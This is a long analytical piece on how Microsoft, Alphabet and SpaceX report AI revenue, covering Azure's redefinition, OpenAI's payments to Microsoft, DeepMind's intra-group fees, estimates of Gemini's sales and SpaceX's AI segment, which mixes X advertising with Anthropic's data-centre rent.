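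Under the new definition, Azure's revenue grew 40%, from $72.6 billion in fiscal 2025 to $101.9 billion in fiscal 2026. Microsoft had reported 41% growth in July. Revenue for the June 2026 quarter was $29.42 billion, up 42% instead of 43%. The products removed from the definition were probably growing a little faster than the rest, which would fit GitHub Copilot's rapid growth, although rounding may explain part of the difference.

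Azure's revenue doesn't set a ceiling on estimates of Microsoft's AI sales, as Amazon's old "Other" line did for AWS's sales. It includes ordinary storage, databases and computing, but it has never included Microsoft 365 Copilot and no longer includes two other AI assistants. Microsoft's AI revenue could in principle be larger or smaller than Azure's total.

GitHub Copilot's move also makes the growth rates harder to interpret. In July Hood said that unexpectedly heavy use of GitHub Copilot had helped Azure's results. Three months later, according to AlphaSense, the same product helped Microsoft 365's business subscriptions beat expectations, while sales of some standard office plans were disappointing. That line's results therefore understated the weakness in demand for office software.

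Outsiders also lost some information about profit. In the June quarter, the operating margin was 58% in Productivity and Business Processes and 41% in Intelligent Cloud, the segment that contained Azure. Most of those two segments is now combined in Agents and Infra. Microsoft's *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data* for fiscal 2025 explains that when a contract covered products in several segments, the company divided the revenue by relative value, using actual prices, separate prices, or estimated costs plus a profit margin. Microsoft therefore had some discretion over each segment's results. But now that Office and Azure are in the same segment, its results can't show whether one is subsidizing the other. eWeek points out that Microsoft also publishes no margin for Azure alone.

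Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release, which covers the quarter to September 2026, contains the first results under the new structure. Agents and Infra had revenue of $76.8 billion, up 25%, which was 83% of the company's total. Devices and Consumer had $15.5 billion, down 3%. Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion, up 48% (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Agents and Infra revenue is close to useless as a measure of AI revenue because, despite the segment's name, it includes Office subscriptions, server software licences and LinkedIn's recruiting services. Annualized, it is about eight times the last AI run rate.

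### Azure and the Digital Markets Act

Under its new, narrower definition, Azure resembles the service that European regulators have been examining under the Digital Markets Act. This EU law places extra duties, such as letting customers take their data to a competitor, on large platforms it calls gatekeepers. The European Commission proposed designating Azure and AWS in June 2026 and made the designations final on December 8 (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. Microsoft has not linked its new definition of Azure to the law, and The Next Web saw no sign of a link, since segment changes of this size take many months to prepare.

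Redefining Azure could not have taken Microsoft below the Digital Markets Act's financial threshold. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, explains that a firm meets the threshold with annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion. Microsoft was worth more than $3 trillion at the end of 2025.

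Azure and AWS fell short of the law's other numerical tests, which include 45 million monthly end users in the EU. Cloud companies sell mainly through business contracts, which make individual users hard to count. The Commission therefore used a process that lets it weigh evidence such as market position and the difficulty of switching. It also argued that heavy investment in AI was reinforcing the two companies' positions. A firm could move products between revenue lines to avoid a threshold based on AI revenue much more easily than one based on the whole firm's size.

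### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft does publish one audited figure closely related to its AI business. The first note to its fiscal 2026 accounts reports revenue of $24.1 billion from commercial arrangements with OpenAI, "inclusive of revenue-sharing payments". Microsoft owns about 25% of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which makes OpenAI a related party, and American accounting rules require companies to disclose dealings with related parties.

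OpenAI buys computing from Azure to train and run its models, and also pays Microsoft a share of its own sales. Microsoft doesn't report the two amounts separately. MZ (2026), a former Azure salesperson who owns Microsoft shares, guesses that the revenue share comes to a few billion dollars. The $24.1 billion excludes what other customers pay Microsoft to use OpenAI's models, whether through Azure or as part of Copilot.

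Commentators have used such figures to estimate how much of Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, calls this dependence unhealthy. The simplest calculation divides $24.1 billion by the $37 billion run rate and gives 65%. But the $24.1 billion is a total for the year from July 2025 to June 2026, while the $37 billion is most likely one quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

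We can roughly correct for this. If Microsoft's AI revenue grew at a steady 123% a year, it came to about $34 billion over the fiscal year, and OpenAI's share was 70%. So the mismatch makes Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI look slightly smaller than it was. The error is far larger with other dates. Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) reports from the quarterly filing that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the September 2026 quarter, about 11% of the company's revenue. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) annualizes this to about $40 billion. Dividing that by the $37 billion run rate from April would make OpenAI 108% of Microsoft's AI business.

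Even with the dates matched, 70% is OpenAI's true share only if Microsoft counts everything OpenAI pays as AI revenue. Microsoft may leave out the revenue-sharing payments, or the rent OpenAI pays for ordinary processors on Azure. If the excluded payments came to $5 billion, for example, OpenAI's share would be about 56%. OpenAI probably accounts for more than half of Microsoft's AI business, but a more exact figure would require Microsoft to publish what the run rate includes.

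### Dependence on one customer

Critics worry that Microsoft would lose most of its AI revenue if OpenAI ran short of money or moved its computing elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. By June 2026 Microsoft's contracted future revenue from business customers had grown 84% in a year, to $678 billion, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. MZ notes that Microsoft's filings began to mention "potential renegotiation of commitments" in the quarter the new agreement took effect, and takes this as a sign that the contracted total is less firm than it looks.

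OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September 2026, up from $6.0 billion in June. The September balance is about 66 days of sales at that quarter's pace. Microsoft generally asks customers to pay within 30 to 60 days, so the balance is a little high but not alarming.

Estimates of how much OpenAI contributes to growth vary widely. Analysts at the investment bank Stifel put it at about half of Azure's growth in fiscal 2026, according to The Next Web. MZ estimates 20–46% of Microsoft's cloud growth. Its range is wide partly because OpenAI's share can be measured against two different totals, and partly because Microsoft did not disclose OpenAI's payments for the previous year, which MZ estimates at $10–15 billion. MZ also traces a widely quoted figure of 69% to a calculation that treated everything OpenAI paid in 2025 as new revenue. Applying MZ's estimates to Azure's restated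 growth of $29.3 billion gives a contribution of 31–48%, and the top of that range is close to Stifel's figure.

Microsoft says that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from customers other than the companies developing the most advanced AI models. That total includes Office subscriptions, so any one Azure customer makes up a smaller share of it than of Azure's revenue alone. The $24.1 billion from OpenAI was 11% of Microsoft's $214 billion in cloud revenue, but it would be 24% of Azure's revenue if all of it came through Azure.

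A better reply is that OpenAI's spending reflects demand from end users. People and businesses pay for ChatGPT and for access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI needs Azure's computers to serve them. On this view, OpenAI is more like a distributor than an ordinary customer, and if it failed, its users would still want AI from another provider. The revenue-sharing payments support this view because they depend on OpenAI's own sales.

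The reply is weaker for the computing that OpenAI uses to train future models. Nobody is paying to use those models yet, so OpenAI has to cover the cost from other income or investors. Microsoft is one of those investors, but by June 2026 it had put in $11.9 billion in total, less than half of what OpenAI paid it in that fiscal year alone, so it can't have been financing most of this revenue itself. Users who left ChatGPT also might not choose a product that runs on Azure. Many might go to Google, which has its own data centres.

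Microsoft could rent OpenAI's computing capacity to other customers. Hood described the infrastructure in July as "pretty fungible", and demand for Azure still exceeded supply. Nadella had said the previous October that the company turned down business that was too concentrated, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Microsoft is therefore well protected if OpenAI moves to another cloud company, but much less so if AI spending falls generally, because its other AI customers would probably be cutting back too.

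## Alphabet: Gemini, Search and DeepMind's internal fees

Microsoft gives a revenue run rate for AI, but Alphabet has mostly published growth rates and user counts, so outsiders have to estimate its AI revenue themselves. This is hard because nearly everything Alphabet sells uses the same family of models, Gemini. By early 2026, the company had 15 products with at least half a billion users each, and all of them used Gemini.

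### Where Gemini enters the accounts

Alphabet's 2025 annual report lists Gemini products in both of the company's large segments, Google Services (which includes Search and YouTube) and Google Cloud.

Search advertising is by far the biggest Alphabet business that uses Gemini. "Google Search & other" brought in $224.5 billion in 2025, or 56% of the company's revenue. Gemini generates AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary results, and powers AI Mode, where people can ask longer, more complicated questions. People search for free and advertisers pay for clicks on their ads, so nobody buys the AI answers. The answers' allocated revenue is therefore zero, as with any assistant that a firm gives to everyone, but their incremental revenue could be large or even negative.

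Consumers pay for Gemini through Google One, a subscription that combines online storage with access to Alphabet's best models. Alphabet reports those sales in a $48.0 billion revenue line that also includes YouTube subscriptions, app-store revenue and Pixel phones. In *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai said YouTube's 2025 revenue from advertising and subscriptions was more than $60 billion. Advertising was $40.4 billion of that, so YouTube subscriptions brought in at least $19.6 billion, which leaves at most $28.4 billion for the rest of the line. Consumer sales of Gemini must be well below that, because the remainder also includes Pixel phone sales.

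Google Cloud, which had revenue of $58.7 billion in 2025, probably contains most of Alphabet's direct AI revenue. Businesses pay by usage to run Gemini on its Vertex AI platform, or subscribe to Gemini Enterprise, which lets employees build and use AI agents. But Google Cloud also sells ordinary computing and security software, and rents AI chips to customers who may be running other companies' models. It includes Workspace, which competes with Microsoft 365 and has Gemini built in, so Alphabet has the same bundling problem that Microsoft has with Copilot.

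### Model development outside the segments

Alphabet records much of the cost of developing Gemini outside both segments, under "Alphabet-level activities", a category of costs with no sales of its own. This category includes "certain AI-focused shared research and development activities", meaning mainly staff pay and computing for the company's general AI models. It also includes philanthropy, severance pay, and shared finance, personnel and legal costs, among them some fines.

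Alphabet's group-level costs totaled $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. Alphabet says these costs are primarily for shared AI research but doesn't publish the AI portion separately. The 59% increase in 2025 may not all be from AI, because the company's legal and related expenses rose by $6.2 billion that year and some of that rise may have been counted at group level.

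Alphabet does charge its segments for the computing they use, allocating data-centre costs generally by usage, headcount or revenue. Google Cloud's profit therefore presumably reflects the cost of running Gemini for its customers, but not the cost of developing the general models they use. The table shows how the two segments' 2025 results would change if Alphabet divided the group-level costs between them. It overstates the effect because it treats the whole $16.8 billion as AI development.

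| Treatment of the $16.8 billion | Google Services profit | Google Services margin | Google Cloud profit | Google Cloud margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as Alphabet reports it | $139.4bn | 40.7% | $13.9bn | 23.7% |
| Split in proportion to revenue | $125.1bn | 36.5% | $11.5bn | 19.5% |
| Split equally | $131.0bn | 38.2% | $5.5bn | 9.4% |
| All to Google Cloud | $139.4bn | 40.7% | −$2.9bn | −4.9% |

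Google Services is so large that its margin hardly depends on the choice of internal fee. Google Cloud's result ranges from a healthy profit to a loss depending on the fee, even though customers pay the same amount in each case.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the costs out. Alphabet would need Gemini for either Search or Google Cloud alone, so no way of dividing the development cost between them is obviously right. The segment rules also let Alphabet report whatever profit measure its chief executive uses. But leaving the costs out makes Google Cloud look better beside a company that sells only AI models, which has to pay for developing them from sales or investors' money. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google Cloud made a profit of $11.1 billion on revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 36%, up from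 about 24% a year earlier. This is good evidence that Google Cloud's sales cover its running costs, but much weaker evidence that they would also cover the cost of developing the models.

Even the group-level costs lag behind Alphabet's spending, because the company charges the price of a server to its accounts over several years, as depreciation. Capital spending was $91.4 billion in 2025, while depreciation on property and equipment was $21.1 billion. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports capital spending of $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that spending will serve customers and ordinary searches, but the part that goes to model development will keep adding to group-level costs for years.

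### What DeepMind charges other Alphabet companies

One part of Alphabet's AI research has published revenue. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini, includes a British subsidiary, DeepMind Technologies Limited, which has to file its own audited accounts. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) gives turnover, the British term for revenue, of £1,527 million for 2023, up from £1,081 million in 2022. The next year's edition gives £1,325 million for 2024. Turnover therefore rose by 41% and then fell by 13%, but these changes don't measure sales of AI to customers, because the turnover comes from fees charged within Alphabet.

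All of this turnover comes from other Alphabet companies, which pay DeepMind for research. DeepMind bases its fees on its financial results, as agreed with those companies, and adds a margin. Its costs therefore largely determine its turnover. Administration expenses, which are nearly all of its costs, fell from £1,391 million to £1,114 million in 2024, and turnover also fell.

DeepMind attributes the lower costs to a reduction in recharges, the costs that other Alphabet companies pass on to it. Staff and related costs rose by 22%, from £826 million to £1,012 million, while all its other administration expenses fell from £564 million to £102 million. The accounts don't itemise those other expenses, but they may have been largely for computing. If so, Alphabet may have begun recording the same computing in a different subsidiary.

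Profit after tax nevertheless rose from £113 million to £174 million because the gap between fees and costs widened. Turnover exceeded administration expenses by about 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. At the 2023 markup, turnover in 2024 would have been about £100 million lower for the same research. Alphabet may have agreed to a higher margin. DeepMind may instead earn its margin only on staff costs and pass on other costs without one, but that would explain only part of the rise, since the markup as a share of staff costs also rose, from about 16% to 21%.

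None of these figures measures demand for Gemini. DeepMind's fees would have been much the same if Gemini's sales had doubled in 2024 while DeepMind employed the same researchers at the same pay. Its turnover would fall if Alphabet moved some of those researchers' pay to an American subsidiary, even if customers' behaviour didn't change. Turnover did fall in the year Google launched its first paid Gemini plan. Like other transfer prices, the fees are excluded from Alphabet's own revenue and matter mainly for tax. DeepMind's tax charge rose from £35 million to £57 million in 2024.

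The British subsidiary is also a poor proxy for the laboratory. In 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind's teams with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, but the accounts record no effect on the subsidiary's operations. Other Alphabet companies employ the subsidiary's entire workforce. At the end of 2024 its only equipment was furniture and fittings worth £176,000, so the computers that trained Gemini must have belonged to somebody else. At $1.25 to the pound, the subsidiary's costs that year were about $1.4 billion, or 13% of Alphabet's group-level costs.

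Ernst & Young tested the calculations behind the recharges when it audited the accounts, so DeepMind's turnover is more reliable than Microsoft's AI run rate in the sense that the arithmetic is probably right. The run rate has faults, but it at least measures money from customers.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 and 2024

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, faced this problem when estimating the revenue of the leading AI developers. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it could use figures from the press, mostly from investor documents or company executives. For Google DeepMind, it had only the turnover in the British accounts, which it set aside because the money came from within Alphabet. Instead, it estimated Gemini's sales to outside customers by comparing Gemini's usage with that of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

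Epoch AI estimated Google's subscription revenue using monthly users of the chatbots' mobile apps, downloads of those apps, and visits to the chatbots' websites. It assumed that Google earned about as much per user, download or visit as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Each measure gave an estimate for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI combined the three using a geometric mean (the cube root of their product) so that one very high estimate would not dominate.

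Epoch AI estimated revenue from software developers in a similar way. Developers use a model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and they read technical documentation to learn how. Epoch AI counted visits to each company's documentation and assumed that the companies earned similar API revenue per visit. It added the two results together, then worked backwards through 2023 and 2024 using the monthly growth of each measure. It set subscription revenue to zero before April 2024 because Gemini's first paid plan began that February with a two-month free trial.

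The weak point is the assumption about revenue per use. Epoch AI gave Gemini's revenue per use a 90% confidence interval from one-fifth of its rivals' level to five times that level. If ChatGPT had earned $1 a month per app user, for example, the interval for Gemini would run from 20 cents to $5, a 25-fold range. Averaging the estimates based on users, downloads and visits doesn't help much, because they probably share the main error. If Gemini's users were less willing to pay than ChatGPT's, all three estimates would be too high.

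Epoch AI pointed out a bias in the API estimate. Other developers had copied the format of OpenAI's API, so people using unrelated models sometimes read OpenAI's documentation. These extra visits make OpenAI's revenue per visit look too low, which would pull down the estimate for Gemini. I would expect the subscription estimate to be biased upward, but it's hard to be sure without knowing how many people tried Gemini only because it was already on their phones.

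Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic differed from other public estimates by at most 15%, but its estimates for Google DeepMind differed by 48% to 85%. Epoch AI cautioned that the other estimates might not have been limited to revenue from outside customers, so some of the gap may exist because they counted different revenue. Epoch AI excluded sales of other companies' models through Google's cloud and any extra advertising revenue that AI Overviews brought to Search. It thought this advertising revenue might be much larger than Gemini's sales to outside customers.

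The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The Gemini app has since passed 1 billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), and large companies buy Gemini through cloud contracts that hardly show up in web traffic. Alphabet's disclosures are a better starting point for estimating sales in 2026.

### Turning Alphabet's AI figures into dollars

In the most useful of those disclosures, Alphabet (2026) said on its April 2026 earnings call that Google Cloud's revenue from products built on its generative AI models had grown nearly 800% in a year, to almost nine times the earlier amount. Alphabet didn't give the starting amount, but the rest of Google Cloud's results limit what it could have been.

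Google Cloud's revenue that quarter was $20.0 billion, up 63%, or about $7.7 billion. If AI products accounted for all of this growth, and their revenue was nine times what it had been, they brought in about $8.7 billion in the quarter, or $35 billion a year. This is certainly too high, because ordinary cloud services and rented AI chips were growing too.

Alphabet called "AI solutions" the largest contributor to Google Cloud's growth. If the growth came from four sources (AI solutions, AI chips and related infrastructure, the ordinary cloud platform, and Workspace), the largest must have supplied at least 25% of it, or $1.9 billion. That implies a lower limit of about $2.2 billion for AI product revenue in the quarter, or $9 billion a year.

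The range of $9–35 billion is wide, but narrower than Epoch AI's fivefold uncertainty in each direction. It depends on "AI solutions" and "products built on our gen AI models" being roughly the same thing, which Alphabet has not confirmed. If Alphabet rebuilt an existing product around Gemini and began counting its sales, growth could also come partly from relabelling, as seems to have happened with Adobe's AI-influenced revenue. The range covers only the first quarter of 2026 and excludes consumer subscriptions.

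Alphabet also reports how many tokens, which are words or pieces of words, its models process for API customers. The rate rose from 10 billion a minute at the end of 2025 to 16 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, put it at about 22 billion in the second. By the third quarter it was nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo. That is about 17 quadrillion tokens a year, which would bring in $1.7 billion at an average price of 10 cents per million tokens, or $17 billion at $1. Customers pay different prices for different models, so the average could change considerably even if no price did. Token counts are therefore better for showing that usage is growing than for estimating revenue.

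Other figures are harder to convert into revenue. Paid users of Gemini Enterprise grew 40% in the first quarter of 2026, but Alphabet didn't disclose how many there were or what they paid. Nearly 90% of the hundred largest American companies use the product, but that could mean a few employees at each company or the entire staff. Alphabet had 350 million paid consumer subscriptions in the same quarter, including YouTube subscriptions. The Gemini app's billion users include people who pay nothing.

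More than 30% of customers' spending on Search ads went through AI Max and Performance Max, two kinds of AI-enabled campaign. Applying that share to the quarter's Search revenue of $60.4 billion gives at least $18 billion. Most of those advertisers would presumably have bought ads from Google anyway, so the additional revenue from AI is probably far smaller.

Alphabet could publish a better figure for direct AI revenue fairly easily. It already publishes one total for YouTube's advertising and subscriptions, which are in two different revenue lines. It could do the same for API access, Gemini Enterprise and the Google One plans that include its best models, though it would need a rule for dividing the price of those plans between Gemini and storage. The total would still exclude Search.

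### Measuring what AI answers add to Search

Search and other advertising brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, half of Alphabet's revenue, so even a small percentage change from AI answers would be a lot of money. Pichai said in July that AI Mode was producing "an incremental increase in Search queries overall". But advertising revenue also depends on how much Google earns from each search, and an AI answer may satisfy people who would otherwise have clicked on an ad.

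An increase in searches is not enough to show whether AI answers raise or lower Google's search revenue, because they may also reduce the revenue from each search. If AI answers lead people to search 10% more but reduce revenue per search by 4%, total search revenue is 1.10 × 0.96, or 5.6% higher than it would have been without them, a gain of about $3.4 billion a quarter. If searches rise by the same 10% but revenue per search falls by 12%, total search revenue is 3.2% lower, a loss of about $2.1 billion a quarter.

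The third-quarter results count slightly against the optimistic view. Xinhua reports that, according to Pichai, searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. But *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that paid clicks grew 8%, compared with 11% over the first nine months. The average price of a click rose 4%, and the two increases together account for the 12% growth in Search revenue, down from 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. Google may have been getting fewer paid clicks per search because AI answers were replacing them. But the extra searches may also have been on subjects that attract few advertisers, such as football scores during the summer's World Cup. Exchange rates had also helped the first quarter's results.

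An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Google could withhold AI Overviews and AI Mode from a random group of users for several months, then compare its advertising revenue per person in that group with its revenue per person among other users. It would need to select people rather than individual searches. Removing AI answers from a random sample of searches would show whether those searches produced more ad clicks, but not whether people who regularly see AI answers come back more often.

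Advertisers' budgets complicate the comparison. Suppose an advertiser will spend $1,000 a month on Google whatever happens, and people who see AI answers click on more of its ads. More of the $1,000 then goes to clicks from that group and less to clicks from the other group. Google would measure a difference between the groups even though its total revenue hadn't changed. It could reduce this problem by withholding AI answers from whole regions, because many advertisers set a separate budget for each region, but the result would be less precise because there are fewer regions than users to compare.

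An experiment lasting a few months may also be too short. Someone who loses AI answers will probably keep using Google out of habit at first, but might move to ChatGPT over several years. Incremental revenue should include the advertising revenue that Google would lose this way, which may be the largest part. Alphabet also says it develops new products for users first and earns money from them later. It was still testing new kinds of ads in AI Mode in April 2026, so an experiment then would have missed any later revenue from those ads.

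Pichai's claim about extra searches suggests that Google has made some comparison of this kind, but he did not give the size of the increase or the method. Outside researchers could make a partial comparison by recruiting volunteers, using a browser extension to hide AI answers from a random half of them, and counting searches and ad clicks in each group. They would not know what advertisers paid for each click, so they would have to assume an average price, and they could not observe how advertisers changed their bids.

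The experiment may also become harder to define as Google's products change. Google has combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, and Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, describes both as merging with traditional Search into a single product. Google could still hide a summary at the top of a page for the experiment. But if the model eventually chooses the results, writes the page and places the ads, the version without AI would be a different search engine, which Google would have to maintain just for the comparison.

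## SpaceX: an AI segment formed by merger

Neither Microsoft nor Alphabet publishes an audited total for AI revenue. SpaceX, which launches rockets and sells satellite internet through Starlink, has an audited segment called "AI". The segment's revenue was $3.2 billion in 2025, but well over half of that came from advertising on the social network X.

Elon Musk controlled X, xAI and SpaceX before they merged. He bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. His AI company, xAI, which develops the Grok models and chatbot, acquired X on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX published its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it first sells shares to the public, on May 20 and listed its shares in June.

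After the mergers, SpaceX adopted three segments: Space, Connectivity (mainly Starlink) and AI. SpaceX has reasonable grounds for grouping X and Grok in the AI segment. Grok draws on X's posts, X brings Grok to a large audience, and the rules base segments on how Musk, as chief executive, reviews the business. But the name "AI" describes only part of what the segment sells.

### What the $3.2 billion contains

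The prospectus divides the AI segment's revenue into two lines:

| Revenue, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 2,323 | 1,728 | 1,844 |
| AI solutions and infrastructure | 638 | 892 | 1,357 |
| AI segment | 2,961 | 2,620 | 3,201 |

The second line combines premium subscriptions to X and Grok, data licences, and API access to Grok models. The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter, points out that SpaceX published neither Grok's subscription revenue nor xAI's API revenue. The AI segment made up 17% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, or 7.3% without the advertising, rather than the 6.7% the newsletter reported.

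SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised version of the prospectus, attributes $365 million of the second line's growth in 2025 to subscriptions and $88 million to data licensing. The line grew by $465 million, so everything else, including API access, added $12 million. The same subtraction gives $7 million of growth for 2024, and SpaceX says that substantially all of the segment's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from X. API sales in 2025 were probably no more than a few tens of millions of dollars, unless they grew more than these figures show and a fall in some other item offset the difference.

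### How much came from Grok

The highest defensible estimate of Grok's 2025 revenue counts every subscription that includes it. X's premium subscribers get access to SpaceX's latest models, so they are buying a bundle, as Office subscribers with Copilot are. The $1,357 million also includes data licensing, which must be subtracted. SpaceX doesn't give total data licensing revenue, but it rose by $90 million in 2024 and $88 million in 2025, so it must have been at least $178 million in 2025. That leaves at most $1,179 million for Grok. This estimate is generous because X was already selling subscriptions when Grok had barely launched.

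The narrowest figure counts only API access and SpaceX's subscriptions for Grok itself, SuperGrok and SuperGrok Heavy. The two plans had about 900,000 subscribers at the end of 2025. If that number rose steadily from near zero during the year and subscribers paid an average of $30 a month (an assumed price), they paid about $160 million in total. Adding $12 million for API access brings Grok's revenue to roughly $170 million, a seventh of the widest figure. The estimate would be lower if most subscribers joined late in the year, and higher if many chose the more expensive plan. The true figure is unlikely to be much more than $200 million higher, because revenue from X and Grok subscriptions together grew by only $365 million.

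Both figures leave out advertising. SpaceX says Grok helps advertisers create campaigns, so some advertising revenue may be incremental revenue from Grok. But advertising revenue grew by only $116 million in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 it was $100 million lower than a year earlier. SpaceX blames the fall on a rebuild of its advertising platform.

The company's user numbers have the same problem as its revenue. It reports about 550 million "monthly active AI users across Grok and X", but only about 117 million of them used Grok's AI features.

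### Recasting the years before the merger

A company that buys another normally includes the acquired firm's revenue only from the date of purchase. The rule is different when the same owner already controls both companies, as was the case here, so SpaceX recast its accounts to include xAI and X in every year shown.

As a result, SpaceX has AI revenue of almost $3 billion for 2023, the year Musk founded xAI. Revenue fell 12% in 2024 as advertisers left X, but a forecaster who knew only the segment's name might conclude that demand for AI had weakened. The losses are also easy to misread. The segment lost $4.0 billion in 2023, including $3.8 billion from writing off the Twitter brand after the name change. The 2025 loss includes $487 million of restructuring charges stemming from the Twitter takeover.

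PricewaterhouseCoopers audited the recast annual figures. It dated its original report March 30, 2026, and its work on the merger and the new segments May 7. The audit is good reason to trust the amounts, but an auditor doesn't certify that "AI" accurately describes advertising on X.

As a private company, xAI did not have to publish accounts, but the merger has given outsiders audited costs for a major AI developer. The segment's research and development spending rose from $186 million in 2023 to $1.2 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025. SpaceX says this spending mainly relates to training Grok and developing other AI products, so including X in the segment distorts the spending figures far less than the revenue figures.

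xAI's revenue remains unclear, which is a problem for forecasts that name the company. Deep Quarry, a newsletter that reviewed the SEC's letters to SpaceX about the prospectus, says they covered, among other subjects, more detailed disclosure on the AI segment. The amended prospectus of June 1 still combined revenue from X subscriptions, Grok subscriptions, data licensing and API access.

### Anthropic's rent

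In May 2026, Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok, agreed to rent computing capacity in SpaceX's Colossus and Colossus II data centres. It pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. The full fee comes to $15 billion a year, or 4.7 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue.

The 35 months at the full rate would bring in $43.75 billion. However, either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is committed to only about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion.

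None of this rent comes from SpaceX's own models. Anthropic uses the computers for its own models and keeps the rights to those models, so the rent is not direct AI revenue. Because Anthropic pays the rent partly with its customers' money, adding its revenue to SpaceX's would count some payments twice.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that if Grok were SpaceX's main advantage over competitors, Anthropic would be the last company to rent the servers that train it. This goes a bit too far, because Anthropic needs computing power whether or not Grok is any good. The rental contract is better evidence that SpaceX had more capacity than it could use profitably itself, and SpaceX describes the arrangement as a way to earn money from unused computing.

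SpaceX can also take the capacity back for its own projects. If it did so to train a larger version of Grok, the AI segment would lose $15 billion a year in revenue before the new model had earned anything. The segment's revenue could therefore fall because SpaceX was investing more in its own AI.

### Growth since the listing

SpaceX includes this rent in the AI segment's revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, the segment's revenue rose 247%, from about $740 million to $2.56 billion. According to SiliconANGLE, computing contracts signed during the quarter brought in $1.6 billion of the $2.56 billion. The remaining $0.96 billion, from X, Grok and anything else in the segment, was about 30% more than the segment's total revenue a year earlier.

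Most of the $1.6 billion probably came from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reports that an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue and suggests that it was Anthropic. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) puts the company's total revenue for the quarter at $7.8 billion, so Customer B paid about $1.5 billion. That amount is consistent with Anthropic's reduced fee in May and June, since two months' rent at the full rate would have been $2.5 billion.

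The contracts signed that quarter included $14.1 billion of future sales. That is less than a third of what Anthropic alone would pay by 2029, presumably because SpaceX can't count on rent that Anthropic is free to cancel.

AI revenue nearly tripled again in the third quarter, to $7.6 billion, and overtook Starlink's (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). SpaceX's total revenue was $14.6 billion (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). Three months of Anthropic's rent at the full rate is $3.75 billion, or 49% of the segment's revenue and 26% of the company's. If X and Grok brought in as much as in the second quarter, they made up only about 13% of the segment's revenue.

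Gerut attributes the growth to computing leases, Grok and the acquisition of Cursor, a tool for programmers that SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion in shares. Musk did not control Cursor beforehand, so under the ordinary rule SpaceX should count Cursor's sales only from the date of the purchase. Part of the segment's growth would then come from buying a business that already had customers. Growth rates that span the xAI merger don't have this problem, because SpaceX recast the earlier figures to include xAI.

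SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in August that a run rate of $100 billion by December was within reach because of cloud contracts and the Cursor purchase (Fortune, 2026).

### Whether Starlink pays for Grok

In SpaceX's 2025 accounts, Connectivity made an operating profit of $4.4 billion and AI lost $6.4 billion. The two results appear together only because the accounts were recast to include xAI, which was a separate company throughout 2025 and had no claim on Starlink's profits. SpaceX could have lent money to xAI or invested in it, but combined accounts remove dealings between the companies they combine. The accounts therefore don't show whether Starlink funded xAI that year, as The Next Web's description of it as "the cash machine funding everything else" would suggest.

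Starlink also produces too little cash to fund most of the AI segment's spending. A rough measure of the cash a segment produces is its adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation, share-based pay and some one-off costs) minus its capital spending. The prospectus gives both for each segment:

| Adjusted EBITDA minus capital spending | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | $3.0bn | $0.8bn |
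| Space | −$3.2bn | −$1.4bn |
| AI | −$14.0bn | −$8.3bn |

Connectivity's entire surplus would have covered 21% of the AI segment's shortfall in 2025 and 9% in the first quarter of 2026. Space could have used the whole surplus in both periods. Most of the money for AI must have come from investors, lenders and existing cash. The combined companies raised $18.8 billion from selling shares in 2025 and borrowed another $16.1 billion, before repayments. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that their cash fell by $8.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, to $15.85 billion.

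We can't trace which dollars paid for Grok. SpaceX says it can move spending between segments as its priorities change. After the merger, Starlink's profits may have funded AI, or they may have funded rockets while investors' money funded AI. Total spending would be the same in either case.

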